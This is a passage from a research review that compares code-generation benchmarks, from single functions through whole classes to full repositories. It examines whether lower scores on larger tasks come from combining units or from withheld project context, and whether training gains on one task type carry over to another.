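A simpler way to test joining units is to add one more function to a HumanEval task. In *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) paired each original problem with a harder one whose solution has to use the solution to the first. For example, if the original problem is to sum the odd numbers in even positions in a list, the harder one might be to find which of several lists has the largest such sum. A language model drafted the new problems, and people corrected the solutions and tests until all of them worked.

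OpenAI's o1-mini solved 96.2% of the HumanEval tasks but only 76.2% of the paired ones. If both functions in a pair were equally hard and joining them added no difficulty, multiplying their success rates would give 0.962², or 92.5%. The actual drop is much larger, but the second problem is harder by design, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop comes from joining the functions and how much from the harder second function. Separating the two would have required giving models the second problem with a working first function already in place.

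Unfamiliarity with the format also contributed to the difficulty. When the prompt included one worked example, o1-mini's score rose to 84.8% and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's from 70.1% to 80.5%. GPT-4o's errors suggest that wrong answers were more common than failures to join the functions. Of its 41 failures, 28 were programs that ran but returned the wrong result. Across models, the next most common problem was a failure to join the functions, in which the code referred to something it had never defined, such as a missing first function.

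The 24 models in the main comparison still ranked similarly on HumanEval and on the paired tasks (Spearman's coefficient 0.89). The rankings differed most for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B before instruction training, which came 19th on HumanEval and ninth on the pairs. Instruction training raised its HumanEval score by 26.8 points but its score on the pairs by only 8.5. Yu and colleagues found the same imbalance in most of the model families they tested. Single-function tests could therefore overstate how much instruction training helps with even a two-function task.

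### One function or several from the same projects

Fu, Guan and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *CoreCodeBench* by taking small and large tasks from the same code, in 12 Python projects. For the small tasks, they removed the central lines of a function and asked models to rewrite them from either a description or the unit tests the function had to pass. For the larger tasks, they removed code from about four functions that call each other, and the model had to restore them all in one answer.

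The table covers five of the 16 models and gives the percentage of tasks each one solved. The formula columns show the single-function score raised to the power of the average number of functions, which is 3.85 for the tasks with descriptions and 4.07 for those with tests.

| Model | Description: one function | By the formula | Several functions | Tests: one function | By the formula | Several functions |
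|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.6 | 17.5 | 13.9 | 61.4 | 13.7 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.9 | 15.8 | 3.8 | 61.0 | 13.3 | 8.1 |
| o4-mini | 59.3 | 13.4 | 6.6 | 70.2 | 23.7 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 11.9 | 5.7 | 46.4 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Grok-3 | 56.2 | 10.8 | 14.5 | 53.7 | 7.9 | 7.4 |

On the tasks with descriptions, 12 of the 16 models did worse than the formula predicts, the opposite of the pattern in ClassEval. Clustering should raise scores above the formula's prediction, so something about the larger tasks must be lowering them. This shortfall is better evidence that joining units adds difficulty than the gap in ClassEval-Pro is, because the researchers tested the single functions outside the larger task.

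But some of the larger tasks also give a model less information about each function, as well as more functions to write. They remove the code of helper functions and leave only the name and inputs, without the detailed description that a single-function task provides. When the prompt included tests, nine of the 16 models did better than the formula predicted, so the shortfall mostly disappeared. This suggests that missing information caused at least part of the shortfall.

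Some of the low scores may also come from the output format. Doubao-1.5-pro solved 57.7% of the single functions with descriptions but none of the 167 larger tasks, while Llama 3.1 70B, which was much weaker on single functions, solved 4.9% of the larger tasks. Doubao may have had trouble returning four functions in the required layout. Nearly all the models wrote the functions in the order the prompt listed them. Fu and colleagues suggest this shows a lack of planning skills, but a programmer with a good plan might also use that order.

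The type of task also affects how well single-function scores predict the models' ranking on larger tasks. Spearman's coefficient between the single-function and several-function scores is 0.83 when models are given tests and 0.49 when they are given descriptions. The second figure is low partly because most models solved fewer than 10% of the larger tasks, so only a few tasks separate them. Fu and colleagues report a strong correlation for bug fixing, the third type of task, but they had only ten bug-fixing tasks with several functions. Fifteen of the 16 models solved none of those ten, so the correlation depends on partial credit.

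### The same function, alone and as part of a file

*PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) covers a wider range of sizes. Its tasks come from 58 real projects in five programming languages. Models had to write 2,324 single functions, 150 complete files and the 58 whole repositories. The functions average 29 lines and the files 898.

The best systems completed 71.7% of functions, 76.7% of files and 31.0% of repositories. These figures come from different tools, so they don't show the effect of size alone. The best function result came from a system that searches the project for relevant code, and the best file result came from an agent that could explore the project and edit the file. When the same models answered a single prompt without tools, they still completed a larger share of files than functions. GPT-5.4 completed 48.8% of functions and 55.3% of files, and Claude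 Sonnet 4.6 completed 40.4% and 57.3%.

A file contains at least a dozen of these functions on average. If each function independently had a 55% chance of being right, fewer than one file in a thousand would pass. The actual rate is much higher, partly because a single error can stop a whole file from building, so functions pass or fail together. The model also sees a skeleton with descriptions of all the functions when it writes a file, whereas for a single function without tools it sees only that function's description and interface.

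The researchers then compared the same 1,891 functions under both conditions. They took each function from the file the model had written, put it into the original project, and ran the same tests they had used on the version written alone.

| Model | Written alone (%) | Written as part of the file (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.1 | 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.2 | 51.6 |

The model wrote better functions when it also wrote the code around them. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance with this many functions, and they contradict the idea that a model writes worse code whenever it has to write several units together. Seeing the neighbouring code may give the model more information about what a function should do, which the surrounding project can also provide. Each function ran inside the original code, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model's own functions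 work with each other. The file scores do test this, and they are no lower than the function scores.

Yang and colleagues also report that rankings change with the size of the task. Without tools, GPT-5.4 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by eight points on functions but trails it by two on files. Two points on 150 files is only three files, so this reversal is weak evidence that a model's ranking on functions doesn't carry over to files.

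### Whether tests and feedback close the gap

Programmers rarely write a whole class without running any of it. To see how much testing along the way helps, Liang and colleagues extended test-driven generation from functions to classes on their repaired ClassEval. The procedure works as follows:

1. The model reads the class skeleton and decides which methods rely on others.
2. It writes the methods one at a time, starting with those that the others need, and sees a few visible tests for each.
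3. The software runs those tests. If any fail, the model diagnoses the problem and tries again, up to three times.
4. When the class is complete, a separate set of hidden tests decides whether it is correct.

All eight models improved by 12 to 26 points over their best result without tests. The two best, gpt-oss-120B and Gemini 3 Flash, completed 71% of the classes. gpt-oss-120B had completed at most 45% without tests, so its gain closed nearly half of the gap to a perfect score.

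Most of the improvement came before any feedback. Only 15 of the 412 methods that gpt-oss-120B wrote failed their visible tests at first and needed repair, whereas more than a quarter of its methods had been wrong without the tests. The tests seem to have helped mainly by showing what each method should do, much as a clearer description would. Replacing the diagnosis step with the raw error message changed the class scores of the larger models by three points or less.

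With test-driven generation, gpt-oss-120B got about 90.5% of individual methods right. The formula predicts that it would get 66% of classes right, close to the observed 71%. Without tests, the formula predicts roughly 28%, far below the observed 45%. The clearer specification provided by the tests probably removed many of the failures that came in clusters, and the number of methods can account for most of the classes that still fail.

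Liang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures largely to dependencies between methods. gpt-oss-120B completed 67.3% of the 55 classes in which one method calls another and 75.6% of the 45 classes without such calls. All eight models completed a smaller share of the classes with internal calls, by up to 16 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash. However, gpt-oss-120B's difference of about eight points has a standard error of about nine. All the models attempted the same classes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would provide. Classes with internal calls may also be harder for other reasons, such as having more methods.

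Feedback helps less reliably when the model has to write its own tests. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* gave four copies of a model the roles of requirements engineer, architect, developer and tester. The tester wrote tests from the task description, and the developer had up to three rounds to fix the bugs these tests exposed. Compared with simply asking for the class, correctness fell by 37.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 39.8% for DeepSeek-Chat, and rose by 9.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A wrong test can lead a developer to break working code, but the process also added design documents and reviews, so the tests may not be the cause. The improvement that Liang and colleagues reported depended on correct tests that somebody else had written.

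### Whole programs

A model has to join the most units when it builds a program from scratch. Scores on such tasks vary widely between benchmarks. The best model on E2E-SWE completed 67.7% of the programs, but the best agent in PolyCodeEval completed 22.4% of the repositories (13 of 58) from a written specification alone. Models newer than those in PolyCodeEval would probably score higher.

More of the code worked than those 13 successes suggest. The agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced 43 repositories that built, and these passed 91% of their tests on average. The other 15 didn't build. Yang and colleagues found that missing dependencies and mismatched interfaces were common obstacles, and single-function tests would miss many of these.

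When the same agent received a skeleton of the repository containing all the files and interfaces, it completed 18 projects, up from 13, but only 36 built, down from 43. The skeleton specified what each part should do, but it also added fixed interfaces that the agent's code had to match. If having to match these interfaces caused the additional build failures, they are fairly direct evidence that fitting code together is difficult, though a difference of seven projects is small.

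*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether larger projects are harder, using 20 programming projects from a university teaching platform, including a bookstore system and a BASIC interpreter. Human solutions have around ten source files on average. Agents could submit a project several times and received a report on which tests had failed. Passing tests counts for 80% of the final score, and following the rules of the task, as judged by a code review, counts for 20%. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5 scored highest, with 77.85 out of 100.

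Agents often submitted the same project more than once, so the 27.4% of submissions that passed completely is not the share of projects they finished. About 42% of submissions gave wrong answers, 14% were too slow and 5% didn't compile. Many of the mistakes could also have occurred in a single function. In the bookstore project, for instance, a search for the keyword "math" also returned books tagged "mathematics". Other mistakes involved the program as a whole. For example, every agent that built the train-ticket system left out the part that manages seats.

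Project size was a poor guide to difficulty. The agents' scores had a Spearman correlation of −0.32 with the number of files in the human solution and −0.34 with the number of changed lines. With only 20 projects, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, but a moderate effect of size could also go unnoticed. Scores were more closely related to the number of steps the agents took (−0.67). Lu and colleagues interpret long runs as a sign of a difficult project, which fits the data, but the number of steps can't be used to predict a score before the run.

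The number of files in human solutions may also be a bad measure of how much joining a model has to do. In ProgramBench, models rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Yang and colleagues found that the models tend to put everything in a single file, unlike human programmers. The tests accept this design, so a model can complete a large program without making many files work together, although the functions inside the single file still have to.

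## Does the difficulty come from the surrounding project?

Models may also do worse on larger tasks because real code depends on the project around it, which could make even one function hard to write. Suppose the company that runs the vending machine keeps its prices in its own `Money` type and records every sale through a shared helper function. A model writing the purchase method has to use both, and it may have no way to guess the helper's name, however well it knows Python. HumanEval's functions never depend on project-specific code like this. If such details cause most of the difficulty, single-function tests fall short because they leave out the project, and asking for several functions at once would not fix that.

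### Standalone and dependent functions

In *CoderEval*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined functions from the 100 most popular Python projects and the 100 most popular Java projects on GitHub. More than 70% of the functions needed something beyond the language and its standard libraries, such as a variable in the same class or a helper in another file.

The researchers then built a benchmark of 230 Python and 230 Java functions from real projects and tested three models on it. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

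| Model | Python, standalone | Python, dependent | Java, standalone | Java, dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 35.9 | 15.5 | 64.9 | 19.7 |
| PanGu-Coder | 19.5 | 8.9 | 43.9 | 15.6 |
| CodeGen | 18.1 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 7.3 |

Scores on dependent functions were less than half as high in every case. Each task asks for only one function, so the drop can't come from trouble writing several functions that fit together. The models rank in the same order in all four columns, but ChatGPT is far larger than the other two, so this was an easy case for prediction.

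The models could not see the projects, though. Their prompts contained only the function's description, name and inputs, so a model could use one of the project's helper functions only by guessing the helper's name. The drop therefore doesn't show whether the models would struggle with a project they could read.

The two groups of functions also differ in other ways. ChatGPT solved 52.3% of the Python functions that need nothing but the language itself, but 15.4% of those that need a standard library, though both kinds count as standalone. It did better on functions that rely on other code in the same file (21.0%) than on those that need a standard library. Some of these groups have fewer than 30 functions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but dependence on the project is clearly not the only thing that makes a function hard.

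### The same function with and without its file

A fairer test keeps the function the same and changes only what the model can see. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *DevEval* with 1,874 functions from 117 Python projects. They chose the functions so that 73% depend on other code in the project, the same share they had found in 500 real projects. Each model wrote the functions from a description alone, then again with the code above the function in the same file. Some models also saw the code below it.

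GPT-4 solved 17.4% of the functions from the description alone, 47.4% when also given the code above the function, and 53.0% when given the code above and below it. Its score on dependent functions rose even more, from 11.0% to 53.6%. That is slightly higher than its score over all the functions, so with the surrounding code, dependent functions were no harder for it than standalone ones. This suggests that much of the drop in CoderEval came from hiding that code.

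Without the file, GPT-4's answers used about 17% of the functions, variables and other project elements that the correct solution used. With the file, they used 71%. GPT-4 probably guessed some of the 17% from common naming habits, since a function that sends a request is often called `send_request`. A model may also fail to use the right code when it's in the prompt. In one case, GPT-3.5 called `create_connection`, which didn't exist, although its prompt contained a suitable function named `connect`.

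GPT-4's 53.0% is still far below the 88.4% that Li and colleagues list for it on HumanEval. Hidden helper functions in other files may explain some of this gap, but they don't explain why standalone functions were just as hard. The descriptions may leave out details that the tests check, or models may be less familiar with ordinary project code than with textbook exercises.

*In Line with Context* (2026), a later study of the same benchmark, found that some difficulty remains even when models receive context. DeepSeek-V3 generally scored higher on functions that neither call nor are called by other functions in the project. These make up 62% of the functions, far more than the 27% that Li and colleagues count as standalone, so many of them must use the project in other ways. The study attributes the lower scores on connected functions mainly to the model's trouble understanding how the parts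 of a project relate, but also notes that isolated functions tend to be simpler.

Newer models still benefit from seeing the project. In PolyCodeEval, GPT-5.4's score on single functions rose by 23 points with RepoCoder, a method that searches the project for similar code, has the model write a draft, and uses the draft to search again. Yang and colleagues found that more elaborate ways of handling context gave no consistent further gain.

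Searching a project can make a task too easy if the search also finds the answer. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) points out that one earlier system's searchable code included the tests for the target function, which may have inflated the system's scores. The 2026 study barred every method from reading test files.

A test that hides the surrounding project can give a poor estimate of each model's score but still rank the models fairly well. In DevEval, seven models wrote functions from the description alone and also with the code above each function. All seven scored between 24 and 30 points higher with the code, and Spearman's coefficient between the two sets of scores is 0.86.

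### RealClassEval

*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab) introduced RealClassEval, the largest comparison of invented and real code for whole classes. It uses 400 Python classes from open-source projects. Half come from CodeSearchNet, a collection of code often used to train models. The other half come from projects created after March 2025, which should be too recent for the seven models tested to have seen in training. The models included GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Codestral.

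Each model received a class skeleton with its descriptions and wrote the whole class in one go, without seeing the project. For comparison, the researchers gave the same models ClassEval's 100 classes. They generated the tests for both benchmarks with Pynguin, a program that runs the original class on many inputs for up to three minutes and turns the observed behaviour into tests. A model's score is the share of these tests its code passes.

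The models passed 84% to 89% of the tests on ClassEval and 25% to 34% on the real classes. If every class counts equally, however many tests it has, the gap is 44 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model.

The real classes average fewer methods than ClassEval's (2.5 in the older half and 3.7 in the newer half, compared with 4.1), so having more methods to write can't explain this gap. The scoring also doesn't fail a whole class for a mistake in one method. Something else about the real classes, or about how the researchers tested them, must have lowered the scores.

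Memorisation seems to matter little. Six of the seven models showed no significant difference between older and newer classes, and the seventh, GPT-OSS, scored nine points higher on the newer ones. If models had gained much from seeing the older code in training, they should have scored higher on the older classes. The newer classes are also longer, averaging 188 lines against 74, which should if anything have made them harder. The paper reports that this difference in length is not statistically significant, which is surprising with 200 classes in each half.

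This test of memorisation has limits. CodeSearchNet stores single functions, so a model trained on it would have seen the methods separately, not as complete classes. Outsiders also can't check exactly what went into the training of closed models such as GPT-5. However, DevEval gave a similar result, with an average difference of about 0.4 points between projects released before and after the models.

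### Documentation and examples

The RealClassEval researchers also tested how much docstrings, the descriptions in the skeleton, helped. They ran every class with all its docstrings, with a random selection, and with none. Complete docstrings added at most about three points, and only two of 28 comparisons were statistically significant. In almost nine out of ten cases, a class passed exactly as many tests with complete docstrings as with fewer or none.

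Showing models similar code helped somewhat more. For each newer class, the researchers found the two most similar older classes and added their full code to the prompt. With partial docstrings, five of the seven models gained a statistically significant 4 to 7 points. With complete docstrings, the average gain was 1.6 points, and no model's gain was significant. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* suggests that examples help most when the docstring describes roughly what a method should do but not how.

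These examples came from other projects, so they could show a common way of solving a problem but not the names of the helpers in the target project. With the examples, errors from failed imports rose from two to seven across three models, probably because the models copied libraries that the examples had and the new class didn't.

Descriptions can still matter, even though docstrings had a small effect. In CoderEval, Yu and colleagues had experienced engineers rewrite the docstrings. ChatGPT's score rose from 21.1% to 26.6% in Python and fell from 35.4% to 27.0% in Java. The Java rewrites differed more from the originals, which ChatGPT may have seen in training. Rewording alone changed both scores by more than removing all the docstrings did in RealClassEval.

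### How much of RealClassEval's gap is missing information?

To show how they make a skeleton, the researchers use a class with a method that returns the result of `get_domain()`, a function defined outside the class. The skeleton says the method returns the domain used to identify part of a web address, but doesn't mention `get_domain()`. A programmer who saw only the skeleton wouldn't know this function existed either.

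The kinds of errors fit this explanation. In ClassEval, 72% of failures were wrong results. In the real classes, nearly half were attribute errors, where code refers to data or a method that an object doesn't have. Another 22% to 24% were type errors, such as passing text where a function needs a number. The paper attributes this pattern to weakness in object-oriented programming, the style built around classes. But a good programmer would make the same errors if they had to guess how the project's objects work.

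The tests may also have widened the gap. Pynguin treats whatever the original class does as correct, including details that a good solution could handle differently. In a random sample of test suites, those for real classes often checked type details or relied on outside packages, while ClassEval's mostly compared simple values. The researchers also examined 78 suites for real classes and found that 69 contained explicit checks, while the other nine checked only whether the code raised an error. Neither inspection shows whether the tests check what the class is meant to do.

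Pynguin's tests covered 58.7% of the branches in the real classes and 93.2% in ClassEval's. More mistakes should go unnoticed in the real classes, because tests can't catch errors in code they don't run. That would make the real classes' scores too high, so the difference in coverage probably did not inflate the gap. But the researchers traced part of the missing coverage in ClassEval to packages absent from their setup, and think the same problem probably affected the real classes. If those packages were also missing when the models' code ran, some working code may have failed.

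The scoring makes comparisons with other benchmarks misleading. A class that passes three of its four tests earns 75% in RealClassEval but zero under pass@1. The new models' scores of 84% to 89% on ClassEval therefore don't mean that they solved more than twice as many classes as GPT-4, which got 37% of them fully right in 2023. The share of classes that passed every test can't be higher than the average share of tests passed, and is probably lower. Stricter scoring would lower the results on both benchmarks, so the gap between them could be larger or smaller under pass@1.

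The researchers split the classes by coupling, a measure of how many other classes a class uses. The gap was only slightly smaller among classes with little coupling, which suggests that dependence on other code does not cause all of it. Adjusting for test coverage shrank the estimated gap by 3% to 4%.

The coupling check is good evidence that project dependence doesn't explain all of the difficulty, but it may have put some classes in the wrong group. For the statistical model that the check builds on, the researchers measured coupling in the code that the language models wrote, not in the original code. If they split the classes by the same measure, a class that depends on the project could look independent, because a model that doesn't know about a project's helpers will tend to write code that doesn't use them.

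*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* concedes that neither check can rule out the effect of withholding the project, because the study didn't provide it for any class. The paper says the missing information probably explains part of the gap, and that tools with access to the project may do better. Its results show that models do poorly when writing real classes from a skeleton alone, not that they do poorly at writing real classes in general.

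### Whole classes with the project available

*Class-Level Code Generation from Natural Language Using Iterative, Tool-Enhanced Reasoning over Repository* (Deshpande, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) did give models access to the project. Its benchmark, RepoClassBench, has 130 Java, 97 Python and 60 C# classes, all of which use other parts of their projects. The tests come from the projects, and a class must pass all of them. The table shows the percentage of classes that GPT-4 completed in each setup.

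| What GPT-4 had | Java | Python | C# |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Description and test feedback | 18.6 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| Repeated search of the project (RepoCoder) | 54.7 | 23.5 | 2.0 |
| Project tools and test feedback | 77.6 | 29.4 | 33.1 |

In the last setup, GPT-4 could look up a class, find the right import or read another method, and it had several chances to fix its code. The second and fourth rows both include test feedback, so the difference between them comes mostly from access to the project. That difference is 59 points in Java, 21 in Python and 30 in C#.

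For one Java class, GPT-4 invented the method names `getRowKey` and `getSortKey` when the real names were `getRowKeyFieldNames` and `getSortKeyFieldNames`. After an error message showed that the methods didn't exist, GPT-4 looked up the class that should have contained them and corrected its code. GPT-4 failed all five attempts with RepoCoder, which couldn't look up the class by name.

Some of RepoCoder's success came from finding near-copies of the target class. When Deshpande and colleagues removed closely related classes from the Java projects, RepoCoder's score fell from 54.7% to 42.3%. The score with project tools fell less, from 77.6% to 72.3%, so most of the gain from those tools came from information about the project rather than code that GPT-4 could copy.

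Descriptions also mattered more here than in RealClassEval. A language model had written the detailed ones with access to the original code, so they often mentioned names from the project. Shorter descriptions, written without access to the method bodies, lowered the score with project tools by 7 to 10 points. Documentation seems to help most when it includes information about the project that the model can't work out.

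GPT-4's results on RepoClassBench suggest that information about the surrounding project matters a great deal. Deshpande and colleagues report that it scored 1.2% on Python classes without the project and between 17% and 29% with search or tools. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* uses the same benchmark to argue that more information may not help much. It cites a baseline of 24% to 34% on Python classes with project context, which is close to the range in RealClassEval, but calls the match only suggestive because the two studies differ in their tests and tasks.

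Even with tools, GPT-4 failed most of the Python classes. These classes average 9.3 methods, three times as many as the Java classes, and use twice as many other parts of the project. Within the Java and C# sets, longer classes also tended to pass fewer tests, with Spearman correlations of −0.50 and −0.57. Class size therefore seems to matter when the project is available, although longer classes probably also depend on more of the project.

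The Python scores may also be too low because the researchers changed the capitalisation of many names, turning `encode` into `eNcoDe`, for example, to prevent models from reproducing memorised code from older projects. GPT-4 with tools completed 44.7% of the classes in Litestar, a project too recent to need this change. Litestar's classes are also shorter, so the unusual spelling may not be why scores were lower on the other projects.

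Five models attempted the Java classes, and withholding the project made them look almost identical.

| Model | Description only | Repeated search | Project tools and test feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.2 | 54.7 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.6 | 31.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.5 | 40.8 | 54.6 |
| Phi-3-medium | 2.3 | 44.8 | 52.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.5 | 10.7 | 19.1 |

All five models completed about 2% of the classes when given only the description, so those scores didn't separate them. With tools, they completed between 19% and 78%. The way a model received the information also affected its rank. Llama 3 came fourth with repeated search but second with tools, perhaps because it was better at deciding what to look up, a skill that function tests like HumanEval don't measure.

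### How to separate size from surroundings

Researchers would need to vary size and missing information separately to find out which causes more of the difficulty. Existing results for GPT-4 on Python code give a rough idea of what such an experiment would look like.

| Task | Project code withheld (%) | Project code supplied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One dependent function (DevEval) | 11.0 | 53.6 |
| A whole class (RepoClassBench, repeated search) | 1.2 | 23.5 |

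Supplying code from the project raised scores for both functions and classes, and classes scored lower than functions in both columns. But the two rows use different projects, descriptions and tests, and may use different versions of GPT-4. The model also received the rest of the file in one case and search results in the other, so the table can't show how much of the difference between the rows comes from size.

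A proper experiment would use groups of functions that call each other, with each group taken from a single project. The same model would write each function alone and then the whole group in one answer, both with and without the rest of the project. Each function would have the same description and tests in all four conditions. The prompt would also need to include the same outline of the neighbouring functions whether the model wrote one function or all of them. Otherwise, the model would have extra information when writing the whole group.

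Researchers could put each function into the original project and test it separately, and also test the whole group together. If missing information is the main problem, showing the model the project should raise scores for both single functions and groups, and functions written as a group should work about as well as those written alone. If combining the functions is the main problem, the group should fail more often than the separate results would predict, even when the model can see the project.

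DevEval (Li et al.) covers the one-function half of this experiment. CoreCodeBench (Fu et al.) compares single-function tasks with multi-function ones, but its multi-function tasks gave the model less information about each function.

PolyCodeEval comes closest to the full design because it compares the same functions written alone and as part of a file. But models saw descriptions of the neighbouring functions only when they wrote the whole file, so the two conditions differ in both task size and available information. Rerunning the single-function tests with the file's outline in the prompt would help separate these two effects.

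## Do gains on one kind of task show up on the other?

Even if models that are good at writing single functions are usually good at writing whole classes too, training a model on one kind of task may not help it with the other. A developer who trains a model for one benchmark can raise its score above its rivals' without improving its scores on other benchmarks. The model then ranks higher on that benchmark than its ability on other tasks justifies, even if the benchmark ranked other models correctly before. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to train a model on one kind of task and test it on another.

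### Training for SWE-bench, testing on single methods

Shibaev and colleagues at JetBrains Research ran this kind of test on code from Django, the project that supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. If training for SWE-bench makes a model better at coding in general, the model should also do better on other tasks in Django. The researchers took version 4.0.4 and turned each of 359 methods into three tasks:

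- Generation: the model sees a description of the method and the rest of its file, and writes the method.
- Completion: the model sees the file up to the middle of the method, without the description, and writes the remaining lines.
- Repair: the model sees a file with one broken method and the resulting error messages, and has to find and fix the method.

Half of the methods are four lines or shorter. The researchers found which of Django's own tests check a given method by replacing the method with a line that returns nothing and noting which tests failed. They also used 341 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model had one attempt per task, with greedy decoding and no scaffold.

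They tested seven checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that other groups had made by further training open Qwen models to fix reported software issues. The table shows each checkpoint's change from the original model in percentage points. The SWE-bench Verified scores come from the developers' own reports.

| Checkpoint | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
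| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

OpenHands LM 32B, in the first row, is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with extra training, which raised the share of reported issues it resolved on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 37.2%. On the Django methods, it generated nine more correctly than before but completed 41 fewer. It also repaired 120 fewer broken methods, which brought the total to less than a third of what it was. On LiveCodeBench, it solved eight fewer problems.

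Across all seven checkpoints, performance fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons outside SWE-bench and rose in the other ten. Six of the ten improvements are in generation, where every checkpoint except SWE-agent-LM-7B got better. Those six gains are small, at most 17 methods out of 359, but they suggest that a little of the training carried over to writing single methods.

### How much of the decline is formatting?

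Formatting errors explain some of the largest drops. SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its code in tags meant for a scaffold, so the tests couldn't run it. For this reason alone, it failed on 113 methods that the original model had generated correctly. OpenHands LM 32B also sometimes ignored the requested format. Across all seven checkpoints and the three Django tasks, 47.2% of the answers that went from right to wrong had formatting or indentation problems. The rest failed for other reasons, such as code that ran but gave the wrong result.

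Leaving out those two checkpoints gives a fairer picture. On average, the other five gained 25.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.6 on generation, lost 3.7 on completion and 3.6 on repair, and hardly changed on LiveCodeBench (−0.2). Formatting therefore explains the largest declines, but not why such a large gain on SWE-bench Verified came with so little improvement on the other benchmarks.

This may be partly because the models had learned to work inside a scaffold. Shibaev and colleagues repeated the generation task with the SWE-agent scaffold and a limit of ten steps. The original Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 8.6% of the tasks and SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 39.6%, so the training helped a lot with a task it hadn't targeted. But without a scaffold, the original model had scored 64.1% and SWE-agent-LM-32B 66.6%. Even with 75 steps in the scaffold, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached only 63.5%. Its training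 seems to have taught it mostly how to use the scaffold, which helps an agent but not a model that has to write a method in one go.

### Training on one of the three tasks

The researchers also trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models on 3,180 other Django methods. They trained each model separately on generation, completion and repair, producing six models. All six improved on the task they had trained on, by 5 to 23 points. In the 18 comparisons with other tasks, scores fell in 13 and rose in five. The table gives the changes for the 32B model.

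| Trained on | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | +7.0 | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
| Completion | +2.0 | +14.5 | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| Repair | +5.0 | −3.4 | +8.9 | −2.6 |

The three Django tasks use the same project and require code of about the same length, so neither the number of functions nor missing project code can explain why training the model to write whole methods made it worse at completing half-written ones. Small differences in what the model had to do were enough to stop a gain on one task from carrying over to another. Repair training is a partial exception, since it also improved generation in both models.

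Shibaev and colleagues used a standard training recipe and didn't try to find the best one. Training on a mix of the three tasks might well improve a model on all of them. The models are also small by current standards, at 7 or 32 billion parameters, and each score comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little. But the SWE-bench results show the same pattern across several groups' training methods, so a fault in one recipe is unlikely to explain it.

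### Qwen models that change places

The ranking of two models with no special training for SWE-bench also reversed on one of the Django tasks. Qwen3-32B beats Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by 23.0% to 7.0% on SWE-bench Verified and by 61.0% to 28.2% on LiveCodeBench, but loses by 43.5% to 60.2% on the Django completion task. The two are close on generation and repair, although 89 of the bugs in the repair task came from Qwen3-32B's own failed attempts, which may have put it at a disadvantage there.

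Shibaev and colleagues call this reversal suggestive rather than definitive, and it involves only one pair of models. They also ran eight commercial models to check that the tasks were solvable, and those results are consistent with it. Gemini 3 Pro came second on generation, first on completion and last on repair. Across the eight models, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.55 between generation and completion but only 0.26 between generation and repair. The models' generation scores all lie between 75% and 88%, and this narrow range probably explains some of the disagreement.

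The researchers concede that benchmarks capture coarse differences and that stronger classes of models tend to beat weaker ones on most tasks. Their warning is about models with similar scores and models trained for a particular benchmark.

### From short functions to harder ones

Most of these experiments test whether repository-level training helps with smaller tasks. Anyone who uses HumanEval to guide training needs to know whether gains on small tasks carry over to larger ones. The closest large body of results concerns instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on pairs of requests and good answers. Yu and colleagues tested seven open coding models before and after instruction tuning, on HumanEval and on their own paired tasks, where a second function has to use the first.

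Averaged over the seven models in Yu and colleagues' results, instruction tuning raised the HumanEval score by 25.9 points and the score on the paired tasks by 11.5, so a bit less than half of the gain carried over. The share varied a lot between models. The smallest, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, gained 26.8 points on HumanEval and lost 3.7 on the paired tasks, while OpenCoder-8B gained slightly more on the paired tasks than on HumanEval. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't seem to be the main reason for the smaller average gain on the paired tasks, because adding a worked example to the prompt raises that gain only from 11.5 to 12.5 points.

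In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) found a similar imbalance on new problems. They collected problems from contests on three websites and recorded their release dates. To test a model fairly, they used only problems published after its training data ended. Models' scores on the easy problems had a correlation of 0.72 with their scores on the stricter version of HumanEval.

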